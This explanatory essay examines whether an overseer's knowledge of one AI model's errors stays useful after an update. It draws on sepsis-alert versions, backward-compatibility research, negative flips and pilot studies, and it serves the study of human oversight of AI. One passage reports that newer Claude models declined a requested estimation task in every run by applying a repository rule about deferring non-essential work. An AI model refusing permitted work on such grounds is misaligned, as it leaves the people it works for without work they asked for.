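# Whether Overseer Expertise with One AI Model Carries Over to Its Successor

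## What an overseer learns about a model and what an update changes

An overseer is a person who checks an AI system's outputs or actions and can accept, correct or stop them. Examples include a nurse who decides whether a computer-generated alarm needs a doctor's attention and a programmer who reads an AI agent's code before accepting it. Overseers improve with practice, partly because they learn where their particular system goes wrong. But developers keep changing the systems. After an update, whether a small retraining or a whole new generation of model, the overseer is supervising a successor she has never worked with. How much her expertise still helps is an open question. One view is that an update can make old knowledge misleading, and another is that most of it carries over. A more cautious view is that nobody should assume either before testing the new version.

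### A hospital alarm changes versions

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model. The model gives each hospital patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it several times an hour. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more set off an alert, and staff decided how to respond.

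They had many chances to learn its faults. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) reported that, in a study of Michigan's records, the model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis and sent alerts for 18% of patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the university paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

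The model also had a quirk, meaning a regular behavior of one particular model. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than one who did not, where 0.5 is chance. The figure was 0.87 for all scores up to discharge, 0.62 for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 for scores from before any sign of treatment. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that the patient data encoded clinicians' suspicions, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A nurse with some experience could reasonably have concluded that the alarm mostly reflected what the doctors already suspected.

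Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that had switched to it. The only change to the clinical workflow was which model triggered the alerts. The new version did better at every site, and it still performed fairly well (0.80 to 0.90 on the same measure) when only scores from before clinicians acted on a suspicion of sepsis were counted. Its correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site. A nurse who still assumed the alarm only repeated what clinicians already suspected would now be dismissing useful warnings. Whether any nurse did so is unknown, because the study didn't measure what staff believed about the models.

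### Three layers of expertise

That nurse knows several things, and the update affects some more than others. Replacing the model does not change her knowledge of the task, which includes what sepsis looks like, which other illnesses resemble it, and what a blood test can rule out. She could not judge an alert without this knowledge because, as *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) puts it, a check requires the knowledge to make it.

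She also knows how systems of this type tend to fail. For example, alarms for rare conditions are mostly false. With alert thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the old version's alerts were correct, compared with 13% to 26% of the successor's, so most alerts were still false. Such knowledge should carry over as long as the cause of the failure remains, which here is the rarity of sepsis.

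The last kind of knowledge concerns this model's quirks, such as the echo. It is the most likely to be outdated by an update, but it may also be the most useful part of her expertise on an ordinary day, because it helps her recognize particular alerts to doubt.

Overseers do not always know whether a lesson is about the AI agent or about the work. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes a ledger of 118 failures by AI agents that edited a personal repository of documents and scripts, along with the rules and automatic checks written in response. The study replayed five old failures on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and four of the tasks were finished. In three of them, the failure did not occur, with or without the fix. In the fourth, the model added a file but did not correct the file counts quoted elsewhere in the documentation, and this happened in all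 three runs that lacked the check. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi attributes this failure to the repository, where every addition makes some older sentence false. At least one lesson that had seemed to be about AI agents was therefore about the work itself. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one user and three runs per condition. The original failures also happened on different models and tools, so the replays may not have reproduced whatever caused them.

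### Mental models and error boundaries

Researchers call an overseer's beliefs about a system her mental model of it. Here the term means her beliefs about when the system is right, when it is wrong and what its errors look like. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) reviews a study of a collaborative game in which players' mental models had three components: the system's overall behaviour, its knowledge of various topics, and its behaviour on a single output.

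*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines the idea more exactly. For a model h that produces an output h(x) for each input x, the error boundary is a function f that assigns "true" to every input h handles correctly and "false" to the rest. In its simplest form, the overseer's mental model is another function, m, which marks the inputs on which she trusts h. She computes m from the features she can see, which may differ from those h uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips her medication even though the health record doesn't mention it.

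Where m and f disagree, the overseer either accepts a wrong output, which is over-reliance, or rejects a correct one.

Calibration is a looser requirement. An overseer is well calibrated if her confidence in the system matches how often it is right, which she can achieve on average without knowing where the errors lie. Even the average is hard to get right. In the experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people carried expectations from one task into the next although the tasks were unrelated. A belief 10 points higher after one task raised the starting belief in the next by 3 or 4 points. Earlier studies cited in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) also found that people judge a system less accurate when it fails on an easy task than when it fails on a hard one.

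Bansal and colleagues used a game to test how well people can learn an error boundary. Workers on a crowdsourcing site, 25 per condition, watched objects pass on an assembly line and had to decide which were defective. An AI adviser named Marvin made a recommendation each time. Accepting it earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong, while a button marked "compute" gave the correct answer for no gain or loss. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays 4p − 16(1 − p) cents on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.8. Marvin was right four times in five, so a worker who accepted every recommendation would have earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong. The researchers also generated the true answers at random, so that nobody could learn the task itself. The game therefore isolates knowledge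 of one model's quirks, which is useful for studying whether expertise carries over, although real overseers never work with that knowledge alone.

Workers learned best when a short rule described the errors. They scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of two features (red squares, say) than when it failed on two such combinations, and scores generally fell as the objects had more visible features. One worker learned in stages that Marvin was wrong on all small circles. The worker first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, learned those separately, made another mistake on a red one, and only then realised that colour was irrelevant.

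The regularity of Marvin's errors mattered at least as much. In some conditions Marvin erred only inside the described region, though not every time, and the share of workers choosing correctly still rose with practice. In another, Marvin was wrong on 85% of objects inside the region and 15% of those outside, and the share stayed close to 50%. The payoffs may explain part of this, because accepting Marvin's recommendation outside the region was now worth only 1 cent a round on average, down from 4. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the worst-performing quarter of workers, so the results probably overstate how well people learn. Even so, an overseer whose model fails irregularly learns little about its quirks, and so has little of that knowledge to lose when the model is updated.

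### What an update can change

Developers usually advertise the change in overall accuracy. For the sepsis model, the chance of ranking a septic patient above a non-septic one rose from 0.65–0.84 across the four sites to 0.82–0.92. An overseer who learns nothing else about the update will trust the system somewhat too little.

An update can change where a model makes errors, whether or not the total changes. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* describes an imaginary doctor who finds her diagnostic model most helpful with older patients. An update raises its overall accuracy from 95% to 98% but adds new errors among those patients, and she continues to trust it with them. The example introduces an experiment on such updates, reported in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). The sepsis model developed a similar weakness in practice. Its second version gives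 no reliable score in a patient's first hour if a blood count is missing. The first version did not have this restriction, which left 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan without a usable prediction before onset. The second version is probably also weaker on sepsis that begins in hospital than on sepsis that patients already have when they arrive.

Errors can also look different after an update, so the signs an overseer watches for stop appearing. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi asked agents to estimate how long a mechanical task would take, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave at least double the true time in four of six runs. Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 declined the task in every run because they applied a rule in the repository about putting off non-essential work before deadlines. An overseer watching for inflated estimates would not have been looking for this error.

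An update may change what a confidence or risk score means without changing its scale. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8 for its first sepsis model. For the second, it recommended starting at 25, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A score of 20 is well above the suggested threshold for the first version but below the one for the second. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic also changed the definition of sepsis the model learns from, replacing one based on treatment with a clinical definition called Sepsis-3. The second version also adapts to local data. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a nurse who moved between them would have to reinterpret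 the scores even without an update.

Finally, an update can change what the system is able to do, and therefore what the overseer has to do. For example, someone who learned to check a coding assistant's suggestions one at a time has had little practice judging forty minutes of its unsupervised work.

Some of these changes come from outside the model. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, count revised thresholds, data pipelines and interfaces among the causes. They point out that a change too small to need a new regulatory assessment can still alter how much users should rely on the output. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a doctor who enters the same findings for two matching patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The second diagnosis is not necessarily correct just because it comes from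 the newer version.

### An experiment that would measure carry-over

Records of everyday use make it hard to separate the effects of an overseer's experience from those of model updates, because both accumulate over the same period. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, experienced users approved fewer steps one by one and interrupted more often when something seemed unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that the product was also improving and users were giving it more ambitious tasks. Longer unsupervised sessions could therefore reflect better overseers, a better model, or just more trust.

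A controlled experiment could separate these. Researchers would recruit people who know the task equally well and randomly assign half to practise on the old version until they stop improving. The rest would remain newcomers to the model. Half of each group would then judge outputs from the old version, and the other half would judge outputs from the successor. Nobody would receive feedback during the test, because feedback would train the newcomers.

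The researchers would record both the errors each person catches and the false alarms, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. They would also ask how confident each person is, because an overseer who catches 65% of errors but still believes she catches 80% would not think to ask for a second check. Another group, with practice on a different model of the same type, would help separate general knowledge of how such models fail from knowledge of one model's quirks.

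The result fits into one number, the carry-over score. It is a measure made for this text, not an established one:

carry-over score = (experienced − newcomers, on the successor) ÷ (experienced − newcomers, on the old version)

Suppose experienced overseers catch 80% of the old version's errors and newcomers catch 50%, an advantage of 30 points. If experienced overseers catch 65% of the successor's errors and newcomers catch 50%, the advantage is 15 points and the score is 0.5. If experienced overseers catch 40% and newcomers 50%, the advantage is −10 points and the score is about −0.33. In this last case experience does harm, which psychologists call negative transfer.

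| Errors caught on the successor | Experienced | Newcomers | Carry-over score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the advantage remains | 65% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Experience does harm | 40% | 50% | −0.33 |
| Errors are harder for everyone | 65% | 35% | 1 |
| Errors are easier, above all for newcomers | 85% | 80% | 0.17 |

The last two rows show why the comparison needs newcomers. Experienced overseers drop from 80% to 65% in both the first and third rows, but in the third the newcomers drop just as far, so experience helps as much as before. In the fourth row, experienced overseers catch more errors than before, but their experience now gives them almost no advantage over newcomers. The score is also unstable when the original advantage is small. If experienced overseers led by only 3 points on the old version, ordinary sampling noise could shift the score to almost any value.

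The choice of newcomers also affects the score. If researchers compared senior nurses with first-year students, much of the gap would come from knowing what sepsis looks like. The score would stay close to 1 after almost any update, even if everything the nurses knew about the old model had become useless.

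## The view that an update can make an overseer's knowledge misleading

An overseer learns from experience with an AI system which cases to check for errors and which she can skip. If an update moves the errors to the cases she skips, she may do worse than a newcomer who checks everything.

The best-known argument for this view comes from *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), which treats the overseer and the system as a team that succeeds only if the overseer overrides the right recommendations. Developers almost always train a new version for accuracy alone, without reference to the old version, so the successor can fail on cases the old version handled well. The overseer has no reason to suspect those cases, because she correctly learned to trust the old version on them. Hatherley likewise considers the problem most acute for users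 who already know a system and feel confident in it. Such users may also assume that the latest version is better.

Bansal and colleagues think that telling the overseer what changed can be useful, but they doubt that it is always practical. Developers may release updates too often for experts to retrain each time. An update can also change a model's behaviour in many places at once, and often nobody can produce a usable summary of the differences. The group therefore proposed constraining the update itself.

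### Local and global compatibility

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Here the overseer's mental model takes the place of the older program.

Let h₁ be the old version and h₂ the successor. As before, m(x) is true if the overseer trusts the system on input x, and A(x, u) is true if u is the right action for x. The update is locally compatible with her mental model if, for every x:

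m(x) and A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x))

The definition requires the successor to be right wherever the overseer trusts the system and the old version was right. It allows any number of new errors on inputs where she doesn't trust the system.

A developer with thousands of users can't find out what each of them trusts. Global compatibility therefore leaves m out:

A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x))

A globally compatible successor keeps every correct answer the old version gave, which makes it locally compatible with any overseer at all. Real updates rarely manage this, so the group also defined a compatibility score that measures how close an update comes:

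C(h₁, h₂) = (inputs that both versions get right) ÷ (inputs that the old version gets right)

Later researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version gets right and the successor gets wrong. Under Bansal and colleagues' formula, the score is 1 if there are no negative flips and 0 only if the successor fails on everything the old version got right. They write that the score is 0 if all the successor's errors are new, but an accurate successor can score close to 1 even then, as happens in their own hospital example.

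### The hospital example with numbers

In the example, an imaginary doctor uses a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital soon after discharge to decide who should join a costly support programme. An update makes the model more accurate overall, but it begins to fail on the elderly patients she trusts it with.

Suppose she sees 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are elderly. The old version makes 50 errors, all among the other 800. She checks those 800 and catches 80% of the errors, so 10 get through. The successor makes only 20 errors, but all of them are among the elderly patients, whose cases she doesn't check because she trusts the model with them, so all 20 get through. The update has cut the model's errors by more than half but doubled the number that reach patients.

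The compatibility score barely reflects this. The old version was right about 950 patients and the successor is right about 930 of those, so the score is 930/950, or about 0.98. The table compares this successor with two other hypothetical successors.

| Version | Errors among the 200 elderly (unchecked) | Errors among the other 800 (checked) | Compatibility score | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
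| Old version | 0 | 50 | – | 10 |
| Successor in the example | 20 | 0 | 0.98 | 20 |
| 20 new errors among the 800 | 0 | 20 | 0.98 | 4 |
| 50 new errors among the 800 | 0 | 50 | 0.95 | 10 |

A successor that makes 20 new errors among the patients the doctor checks has the same score as the one in the example, but only 4 of those errors get through. A successor that makes 50 new errors there has a lower score, yet half as many errors get through as in the example. The score counts negative flips whether or not anyone is watching for them. Local compatibility accounts for this, but a developer would have to know what the doctor trusts.

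*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) adds a second score, the share of the successor's errors that the old version also made, because a nearly perfect successor can look compatible even if most of its errors are new. In the hospital example this score is 0, so the developer can at least tell that every remaining error is new. But it is also 0 for the two less harmful successors in the table, so it doesn't distinguish the more harmful one from them either.

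Comparing the doctor with a newcomer shows how her experience can become a disadvantage. Suppose the newcomer checks all 1,000 patients and is as good as she is at catching errors. With the old version, both let 10 errors through, so her experience saves her 200 checks without letting any more errors through. With the successor, he lets 4 through and she lets 20 through. The update is a large improvement for anyone who knows what it changed. If the doctor found out and checked only the elderly, she would also let just 4 errors through, and she would have 200 patients to check instead of 800.

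### An update halfway through a game

To test whether people are misled in this way, Bansal and colleagues returned to the assembly-line game with Marvin, the AI adviser. As before, workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing "compute". They played 150 rounds, and at round 75 an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%.

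Each group of workers received one of three updates. The first made Marvin more accurate but left its error boundary unchanged. The second, a compatible update, narrowed the boundary. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. The third, an incompatible update, made Marvin fail on objects it had previously judged correctly. Both the compatible and incompatible updates expanded the rule describing Marvin's errors from two features to three.

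Compatible updates raised the team's earnings. After the incompatible update, workers earned less with the more accurate Marvin than the researchers would have expected with the old one. Their performance fell when the update arrived and recovered as they learned the new boundary. Hatherley points out that this recovery period could be dangerous in a hospital.

The payoffs help explain the drop. A worker who knows exactly when Marvin fails earns 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round before the update. After a compatible update, a worker who behaves the same way still earns 3.2 cents, because the only mistake is pressing "compute" on some objects that Marvin now gets right. If an incompatible update puts all the new errors outside the region where Marvin used to fail, the worker still accepts 80% of the recommendations, but 15 of those 80 percentage points are now wrong, and the average falls to 0.65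 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents.

Perfect knowledge of the new boundary would have raised earnings only to 3.4 cents a round. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the gain would have been 15 cents, less than the penalty for accepting one wrong recommendation, so an incompatible update could hardly have helped anyone under these rules. The researchers set the penalty high to imitate high-stakes work, which seems reasonable, but the result may not hold where missing an error is about as bad as making an unnecessary check.

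The game is artificial in other ways too. It probably exaggerates the harm in one respect, because workers had no knowledge of the task to fall back on. A doctor might notice that a prediction about an elderly patient makes no medical sense, but workers had no similar basis for doubting a prediction about a blue square. But workers also learned the result of every decision immediately and lost money when they were wrong. A doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a patient has returned to hospital, and may never find out about some patients, so she would probably take longer to notice the change.

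The comparison with the old Marvin is also weaker than it looks, because the line for workers without an update is extrapolated and small differences from it mean little. The gap between compatible and incompatible updates is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that line. It shows that accurate knowledge of an old version can mislead people, but not how often this happens at work.

### New errors from ordinary retraining

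The argument also requires that real updates introduce new errors. Bansal and colleagues tested this on three prediction tasks: whether a convict will reoffend, whether a borrower will fail to repay, and whether a patient will die in hospital. For each task, they trained an old version on 200 examples and a successor on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and a simple neural network. The table gives each model's ranking accuracy, the measure used earlier for the sepsis model.

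| Task | Type of model | Ranking accuracy, old → successor | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Loan repayment | Logistic regression | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Loan repayment | Neural network | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.76 |

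Every successor ranked cases better than the old version did, and every one lost between 24% and 60% of the old version's correct answers.

These numbers are probably worse than an overseer would see in practice, because a model trained on 200 examples gets many answers right by luck, and a better model won't necessarily repeat them. The lowest score, 0.40, also implies that the old version was poor, because a successor that loses 60% of the old version's correct answers can be right more often overall only if the old version was right less than 62.5% of the time. Few overseers would have relied on such a system. The test shows that ordinary training doesn't protect old correct answers, but it is a bad way to estimate how many of them a mature product would lose.

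Srivastava and colleagues made a much smaller change and still found new errors. They trained logistic regression twice on the same 6,000 credit records, changing only the random settings of the training process. Over 25 trials, both versions averaged 70.5% accuracy, but the second got wrong 5.5% of the cases the first had got right, and about 22% of its errors were new. The models had been unsure about many of the flipped cases, but in some a model had been highly confident, and an overseer is most likely to accept those without checking.

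The same researchers simulated a company that scans receipts for fraud. Its finance team keeps a blacklist of fake names such as "Nlke" and "G00gle", which works only if the text-recognition model reads the fake letters correctly. They then updated the model with five times as much data, in which 25% of the labels for certain lookalike characters were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%, and the estimated chance of misreading "Nlke" rose from 55% to 86%. Like an overseer's mental model, the blacklist contains rules that made sense only because of what the old version could do.

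Language models also get some answers wrong after an update that they got right before. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on judging whether documents were relevant to a search. It reports that GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0% of GPT-4o Mini's correct judgments under one prompt and 11.5% under another. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single signal predicts such losses in every setting.

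### Training a successor to keep old correct answers

The group's remedy is to change what the successor learns from. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. A common choice is L = −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. This formula takes no account of the old version. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a second term, which they call dissonance:

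D = L if the old version got this example right, and 0 if it did not

L_c = L + λ × D

The developer chooses the weight λ. Suppose the successor gives the right answer a probability of 0.4, so that L is about 0.92. With λ = 2, the total loss is still 0.92 if the old version got the example wrong, but it rises to 2.75 if the old version got it right. In effect, each example that the old version got right counts three times. The successor can still make new errors, but training now penalizes them more than failures to fix old ones.

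To use the method, a developer runs the old version on the new training data and marks its correct answers. She then trains several successors with different values of λ and plots their accuracy against their compatibility. On all three prediction tasks, the curve for logistic regression was fairly flat at first, so she could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy. Beyond that, each further gain reduced accuracy more. Microsoft suggests that if compatibility would reduce accuracy too much, developers will need good ways to explain the changes to users instead.

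The researchers also tried rewarding the successor for matching the old version's probabilities. This worked less well because the successor then learned from the confidence of a weaker, less well calibrated model. In one variant, it also learned the old version's mistakes.

Dissonance training, like the compatibility score, treats old correct answers that the doctor would have checked anyway the same as ones she would have accepted without looking. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, tried to fix this by giving extra weight to cases from one user's history. Their example is a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises a skin-cancer model's accuracy from 70% to 90% overall but lowers it to 60% on faces, so she gets a worse tool. In tests on records of students answering practice questions, personalising the update improved the trade-off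 between accuracy and compatibility by roughly 20% on average and by more than 300% for one student. Three of the ten students in that student's dataset ended up slightly worse off.

The method assumes that a user's future cases will resemble her past ones, and the researchers ensured this by shuffling each history. The assumption would fail for a specialist who changes clinics. The "users" in these tests were the students whose answers the model was predicting, and none of them had to decide whether to trust it. Martinez and colleagues improved the mathematical trade-off, but they didn't test whether overseers make fewer mistakes as a result.

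### From image classifiers to language models

Much of the later work aimed to reduce negative flips, a simpler target than the overseer's mental model. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) did this for image classifiers with focal distillation, which trains the new model to reproduce the old model's outputs and gives more weight to examples the old model got right. This method is similar to one of the imitation penalties that did poorly in 2019. It probably did better because imitation works better when the old model is good, and the old models in the 2019 test were trained on only 200 examples.

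Another approach is to average the predictions of several models, which evens out random differences from training but makes the system take more computation to run. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) avoids this by averaging the weights of several new models into one. This reduced negative flips as much as averaging their predictions did.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to language models. Companies often specialise a general model for one task by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights. When the general model changes, they have to train the adapter again, and negative flips appear. *MUSCLE* trains a compatibility adapter that starts as a copy of the new adapter. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, training pulls the compatibility adapter towards the new model's probabilities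 if it predicts the token correctly, and towards the old model's if it does not.

The update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, both released by Meta in 2023, produced the paper's best result. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, the ordinary update left accuracy at about 73%, but 10.3% of the questions were negative flips. The compatibility adapter reduced negative flips to 6.1%, a fall of about 40%, and raised accuracy to 79.5%. Part of the fall reflects the higher accuracy, since a model with fewer errors has fewer new ones. As a share of the successor's errors, negative flips fell less, from 38% to 30%.

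The compatibility adapter helped least when the successor was much better than the old version. One update of Microsoft's small Phi models raised accuracy on school mathematics from 3% to 30%. The adapter lowered the new accuracy to 27% and barely affected negative flips, which are questions the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The method also doesn't cover updates that change the model's vocabulary, as the move from Llama 2 to Llama 3 did. It was therefore most useful for small updates between similar models, and a new generation can differ from the last by much more.

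Echterhoff and colleagues also point out that compatibility and negative flips, as defined earlier, don't count changes from one wrong answer to another. These changes can matter because a user may have learned to cope with the old wrong answer. An overseer who knows that a model always confuses two particular drugs can quickly catch that mistake, but she loses this advantage if the successor confuses one of them with a third. Their adapter is therefore also designed to keep wrong answers the same when it can't correct them. On HellaSwag, it made changes between wrong answers less common for the Llama update but had little effect for Phi.

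More recent work has reduced the loss of accuracy, at least for images. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied classifiers that have to learn new categories. Adding categories shrinks the margins around the old ones, so a picture that was once clearly a cat may end up close to the new category "dog". During training, their method gives the new categories an artificial bonus, so the model has to separate the old categories more clearly to get them right. The researchers remove the bonus before the model is used. The bonus alone would leave the new categories poorly learned, so the model also learns from the correct answers of both the old version and an ordinary successor.

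On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the old model covered half the categories and the successor covered all of them. Negative flips fell from 9.15% with ordinary training to 6.09% with the method, while overall error stayed almost the same (32.9% and 32.8%). The method requires training an additional model and tuning a bonus for each dataset. This is a better trade-off than the steep part of the 2019 curves, but the method relies on a fixed list of categories, which a model that writes reports or code doesn't have.

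Researchers have also begun to apply the constraint when teaching models to abstain. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes training a model that already answers questions about images to abstain when a question has no answer, while limiting how many correct answers the model loses. Each lost correct answer becomes an abstention instead of a new wrong answer. This change is much safer for an overseer, because she can see an abstention even in cases she had stopped checking.

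### What compatibility costs

A reasonable objection to this approach is that it ties a better model to a worse one. Hatherley notes that compatibility limits how much an update can improve a system, even when the system needs the update because its patients or data have changed. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that their adapter might pass on the old model's biases, though they didn't test for this. The sepsis model shows how an old model's limits could survive an update. Its first version did best on patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis. Dissonance training would have given those patients extra weight, although the most valuable improvement was to warn about patients nobody had suspected yet.

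Measuring compatibility also requires knowing which answers were right. Hatherley gives the example of sepsis, which has no universally agreed definition or test. Epic changed the definition between its two versions, so an alert could be correct under the old definition and wrong under the new one. A compatibility score for that update would depend on which definition the developer chose.

The penalty also cannot fully make up for bad data. When Srivastava and colleagues tested it on images where some cars were labeled as trucks and some trucks as cars, both accuracy and compatibility improved, but the model often remained worse on cars and trucks than on other classes. They also accept that a developer may sometimes be right to give up compatibility for accuracy, particularly if the new errors occur in rare cases and the stakes are low.

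These are good objections to the remedy, but they don't weaken the claim that an update can mislead an experienced overseer. If anything, they make that possibility more worrying, because a developer who finds compatibility too expensive will release the incompatible version.

Whether compatibility is worth a loss of accuracy depends largely on how long the overseer would otherwise rely on outdated knowledge. If the hospital instead had a compatible successor that was only 96% accurate, it would make 40 errors per 1,000 patients, all among those the doctor already checks. She would catch 32 and let 8 through from the first day. With the 98% accurate successor, she lets 20 through per 1,000 until she notices the change and moves her checks to the elderly, and 4 after that. Both models let the same number of errors through if she sees a quarter of that version's patients before she adjusts.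 If she takes longer, the less accurate model is safer. She therefore has nine months to adjust if the version lasts three years, but only about two weeks if it lasts two months.

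## The view that most expertise carries over

The doctor in the hospital example knew only which patients her model got right. Someone who has worked with a system for a year usually also has some idea why it goes wrong, and that knowledge tends to apply to a successor better than knowledge of particular cases. For example, if an alarm misses patients because their blood tests come back late, an overseer who knows this can expect the same problem from any successor that waits for the same tests, before seeing any of its alerts.

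On this view, overseers mainly learn principles about why a system behaves as it does, and these also apply to cases they have never seen. An update usually doesn't change the task, the source of the data or the general method, so most principles stay true. Overseers lose their list of exceptions, but they can learn a new one.

The rule that alarms for rare conditions are mostly false is a principle of this sort, and simple arithmetic explains it. Let r be the share of patients who have the condition, s the share of those patients the alarm catches, and f the share of all other patients it flags by mistake. Then:

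share of alerts that are correct = sr ÷ (sr + f(1 − r))

Suppose 2% of patients have the condition, and the alarm catches 60% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. The alarm then correctly flags 1.2% of all patients and wrongly flags 9.8%, so about 11% of alerts are correct. If a successor makes half as many false alarms, about 20% of its alerts are correct, and a nurse who assumes that most are false is still right. She would be wrong only if the successor flagged no more than about 1.2% of the patients without the condition, an eightfold improvement. A nurse can therefore judge from the successor's published error rates whether her lesson still holds, provided she understands why most alerts are false and hasn't merely noticed that they are.

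The best evidence that people carry principles from one system to the next comes from studies of pilots and drivers. The researchers were writing about their own fields, and the people they studied mostly operated automation rather than judging its answers.

### From a small aircraft to a jet

Around 2000, pilots often started their first airline job with little or no experience of cockpit automation. *Learning About Cockpit Automation* (Casner, 2003) tested whether they could learn it beforehand in the small piston-engine aircraft that flight schools use. Some of these aircraft had a satellite navigation computer, an autopilot and a flight director, which shows the pilot how to steer to stay on the planned path. The controls look quite different from a jet's but work on much the same principles.

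The study, done at NASA, included 16 commercial pilots with an average of 1,106 flight hours, eight of whom were randomly chosen for training. Before each of five flights, these eight read a textbook chapter, then practised its tasks in the air. The book explained how the automation works as well as which buttons to press. The other eight had no such training before the test.

All 16 pilots then attempted tasks on a computer simulation of a jet's automation, with no instruction or manual. A task counted as completed only if the pilot finished it without any help from the experimenter, even a gesture. The trained pilots completed 77% of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with 54% for the untrained pilots.

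That second figure is high for people with no training in automation, and Casner wanted to know how much of it came from reading labels. Someone who has to open the index page can press the button marked INDEX without understanding the system. Casner therefore analysed the tasks with a helpful label separately from those without one. Untrained pilots did well on the labelled tasks and poorly on the others, while trained pilots did about equally well on both. This is the most convincing result in the study, because the trained pilots had no labels to help them on the second group of tasks and must have used knowledge they brought with them.

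They did best on tasks that resembled those in the small aircraft. Nearly all of them could enter a route and follow the aircraft's progress along it, which works almost identically in both aircraft. Checking whether the navigation database is up to date works a little differently in the jet, but they still scored 88%, against 25% for the untrained pilots. They had little success with procedures that the small aircraft lacked, such as setting the jet's starting position.

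The result that best fits the idea of principles comes from a harder procedure, in which the pilot leaves the planned route and sets the autopilot to rejoin it later. The pilot has to understand the difference between an engaged mode and an armed one, which is waiting to take over. Trained pilots scored 75% on this and untrained pilots 25%. In an earlier study, slightly under 70% of airline pilots managed it just after a training course on the same equipment. The textbook had taught its readers to ask themselves where they were going and how they would get there. One pilot floundered for about thirty seconds, said the two questions aloud, and quickly worked out what to do. Each group had only eight pilots, so one person can move a score by 12.5 points, and I don't rely on the comparison with airline pilots.

 

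Roughly half of the pilots had trouble with a constant-rate descent, in which the autopilot brings the aircraft down at a fixed vertical speed, even though the procedure is almost identical in the two aircraft and most of them had mastered it in the small one. Casner gives no cause, but reports that once pilots had the first step, they could generally complete the rest immediately. They probably still knew the procedure but didn't see where it began on unfamiliar equipment. If so, people can retain knowledge after a change of system and still fail to recall it when it applies. This matters for an overseer because nobody gives her the first step, and she has to notice for herself which output deserves a second look.

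Casner concludes that only general concepts can explain the trained pilots' success. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because no group learned the small aircraft's procedures by rote. It shows that training on one system helps with another, but not how much of the help came from the explanations. The study cites earlier work that gives Casner's conclusion some support. In an experiment by Kieras and Bovair (1984), for example, students who learned how a device worked did better on new but related problems.

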